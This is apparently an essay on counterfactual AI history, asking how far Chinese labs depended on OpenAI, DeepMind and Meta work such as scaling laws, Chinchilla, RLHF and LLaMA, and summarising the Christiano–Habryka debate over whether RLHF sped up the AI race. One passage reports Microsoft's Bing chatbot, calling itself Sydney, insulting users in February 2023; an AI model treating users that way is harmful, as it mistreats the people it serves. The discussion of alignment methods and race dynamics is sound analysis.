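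Chinese labs would still have had Google's open weights to build on. Google released T5, which had up to 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, and mT5, which covered 101 languages, including Chinese, a year later. T5 treats every task as turning one text into another, so it can translate, summarise and answer questions. But developers normally fine-tuned it for each task, while GPT-3 could often perform a task given a few examples in the prompt.

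Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT and Tsinghua's GLM-130B all came out in 2022, two years after GPT-3. All three organisations could build such a model once they knew it was worthwhile, so GPT-3's main contribution was probably to give them a reason to spend the money.

### Scaling laws without OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI's scaling laws had close forerunners. Touvron and colleagues credit Baidu's 2017 study and a 2019 paper led by Jonathan Rosenfeld of MIT with finding power laws for model and data size. Rosenfeld's formula was the sum of a term for limited data, a term for limited model size and a constant. DeepMind fitted essentially the same formula for Chinchilla three years later. Rosenfeld's group tested the formula on image classifiers and small language models, whereas OpenAI tested large Transformers and worked out how to divide a computing budget.

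OpenAI got that last step wrong by recommending models that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Other labs might have done better there without the paper. Google had trained the largest T5 on about a trillion tokens, or 90 per parameter, mostly by repeating the same text. Four years later, 01.AI used almost the same ratio for Yi, with far less repetition.

No other lab seems to have published DeepMind's correction independently. Thomas Scialom, who led work on Llama 2 at Meta, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that he thought OpenAI already knew the result when DeepMind published it. If so, OpenAI had not shared it, so its knowledge would not have helped Baichuan or 01.AI. Other labs would eventually have noticed that their smaller models were still improving when training ended. A delay of about a year seems reasonable, but that is a guess. The loss would have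 been mainly financial. Rethink Priorities estimates that a lab following DeepMind's rule could build a model as good as GPT-3 for about a third of the computing cost, so a lab that didn't know the rule could still have built one by paying about three times as much.

### InstructGPT and its rivals

Google published FLAN in September 2021, four months before OpenAI announced InstructGPT. Google fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on about 60 existing data sets, rewritten as instructions such as "Translate this sentence into Spanish". In October 2021, an international project led by Hugging Face released the weights of T0, a similar but smaller model. Neither used human comparisons or reinforcement learning.

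Instruction datasets such as FLAN were only partial substitutes for OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data as a comparison, and its contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to that model's 78% of the time. Most of FLAN's tasks have short, definite answers, while OpenAI's customers often wanted stories, ideas or advice.

Google came closer with LaMDA, a chatbot it described in January 2022, the same month as InstructGPT. People rated LaMDA's replies for quality and safety, and the model learned to predict those ratings. It then wrote several replies, discarded the ones it rated unsafe, and picked the best of the rest. Google had something like a reward model, but used it to choose between finished replies, not to train LaMDA by reinforcement learning. A company could have built a decent chatbot this way, but it would have cost more to run because it discards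 most of the replies it generates.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences, worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), eight weeks after ChatGPT came out.

Christiano's case for it starts with alignment. The simplest plans for controlling advanced AI involve people judging what a system does and training it to do what they rate highly. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical because human judgements are expensive. More ambitious plans, such as having two AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, rely on the same methods. He argued that safety researchers had to get the basic version working before they could study where it fails.

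He also thought the harm was small. RLHF added little to the commercial value of language models at the time, because training on good examples worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, other companies would have had more reason to develop it themselves. His "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI, including on early language models, brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which was posted there. He saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

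Habryka's best argument is that if RLHF was an obvious next step, someone interested only in profit should have taken it between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He knew of no other lab that had except Anthropic, which he excluded because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had built an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, by September 2022, but DeepMind is also a safety-motivated lab. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have taken that step anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too. LaMDA is probably the best answer to Habryka, because Google had independently collected human ratings and trained a model to predict them.

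Christiano gave other explanations for ChatGPT's success. It was free and easy to use, and its underlying model was much better than GPT-3, an improvement few people had noticed. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good conversations.

Three imperfect comparisons bear on this question. OpenAI released text-davinci-002, fine-tuned on answers that people had rated highly, and then text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the difference was modest. One commenter had found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another noted that OpenAI might have trained the two models on different data.

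The second comparison is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and insulted users in February 2023. Based on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, Habryka concluded that the best alternative to RLHF produced an unsellable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

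Yi's first chatbot is later evidence for Christiano's view, since users liked it although 01.AI reported no RLHF. But by late 2023, 01.AI had a strong base model and could see from ChatGPT what users wanted, so the same approach might have worked less well a year earlier.

Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their language suggested. Habryka put total AI investment, including spending inside large companies, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have raised that by 2% to 5%. He thought OpenAI would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks if it had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go to projects aimed more directly at advanced AI. Both estimates cover the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share is smaller.

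One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most research. But if OpenAI developed RLHF a year early, safety researchers had an extra year to study it and companies had an extra year to profit from it. A longer head start makes both effects larger, so whether the work did more good than harm depends on what people did with the extra time.

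Christiano conceded that he had expected follow-up research such as debate to start working on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited, which he called the most compelling argument against the work's value. He still thought holding RLHF back would have achieved little, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly. A commenter replied that it would be better for everyone to agree not to rush at all.

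Habryka is probably right that ChatGPT intensified the race. Scialom described Meta's leadership as wanting its own ChatGPT "as soon as possible", and Baidu demonstrated a rival within four months. But the case for blaming RLHF is weaker, because LaMDA's approach and Yi's fine-tuning worked well without reinforcement learning. Christiano saw more potential harm in safety-minded researchers helping to train language models than in RLHF.

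### Would Meta have built LLaMA anyway?

Meta's LLaMA gave Alibaba and Baichuan a design and settings to follow. Meta would probably have released some open language model without GPT-3 and Chinchilla, since it had published the weights of RoBERTa, its version of Google's BERT, in 2019. But it is much less likely that Meta would have released one as good as LLaMA in February 2023.

Touvron and colleagues call GPT-3 "a significant breakthrough" and credit it in their first sentence with showing that models can learn tasks from a few examples. They describe their training as similar to GPT-3's and PaLM's and inspired by Chinchilla's scaling laws, and the model sizes they chose reflect Chinchilla's influence.

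| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| LLaMA 33B | 33 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 |
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 |

The largest LLaMA model nearly copies Chinchilla's plan. The smaller ones depart from it for Meta's own reason, which is that a small model trained for longer costs less to run. Scialom later called ignoring the cost of running a model the "Chinchilla trap".

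Meta also had its own reason for using only public data, because it wanted to be able to release the result. Most leading models relied on private or poorly documented text, such as a two-terabyte collection of books.

OPT shows roughly what Meta built when it had GPT-3 to follow but not Chinchilla. Meta finished training OPT-175B in January 2022, two months before DeepMind published its correction, the Chinchilla paper, and made the model the same size as GPT-3. By Touvron and colleagues' figures, OPT took about 809,000 chip-hours to train and LLaMA 13B took 135,000, a sixth as many. LLaMA 13B still beat GPT-3 on most tests. Not all of the improvement was due to Chinchilla, because a different team built LLaMA and used different data. But without DeepMind's paper, Meta's next open model might well have been another very large one that few Chinese developers could afford to run.

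GPT-3 would have been harder to replace, because PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla all followed it. OpenAI also influenced LLaMA through its programming model, Codex. According to *Notes on "Mistral 7B's secrets" talk by Lample* (2023), a listener's summary of a talk by one of LLaMA's creators, the team had been trying to solve mathematical problems, but Codex was available only through an online service, which limited what they could do with it. If GPT-3 had appeared six months to a year later, LLaMA would probably have been delayed by about as much.

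Meta began work on the first LLaMA before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so ChatGPT did not prompt it. Touvron and colleagues estimate that they used 2,048 chips for about five months, which means they must have been at work by September. ChatGPT later influenced Llama 2, which Meta built as a chatbot. Scialom said that OpenAI and Anthropic had published only the basics of RLHF at that scale. Meta had to find out for itself how many human judgements to collect and how often to retrain the model.
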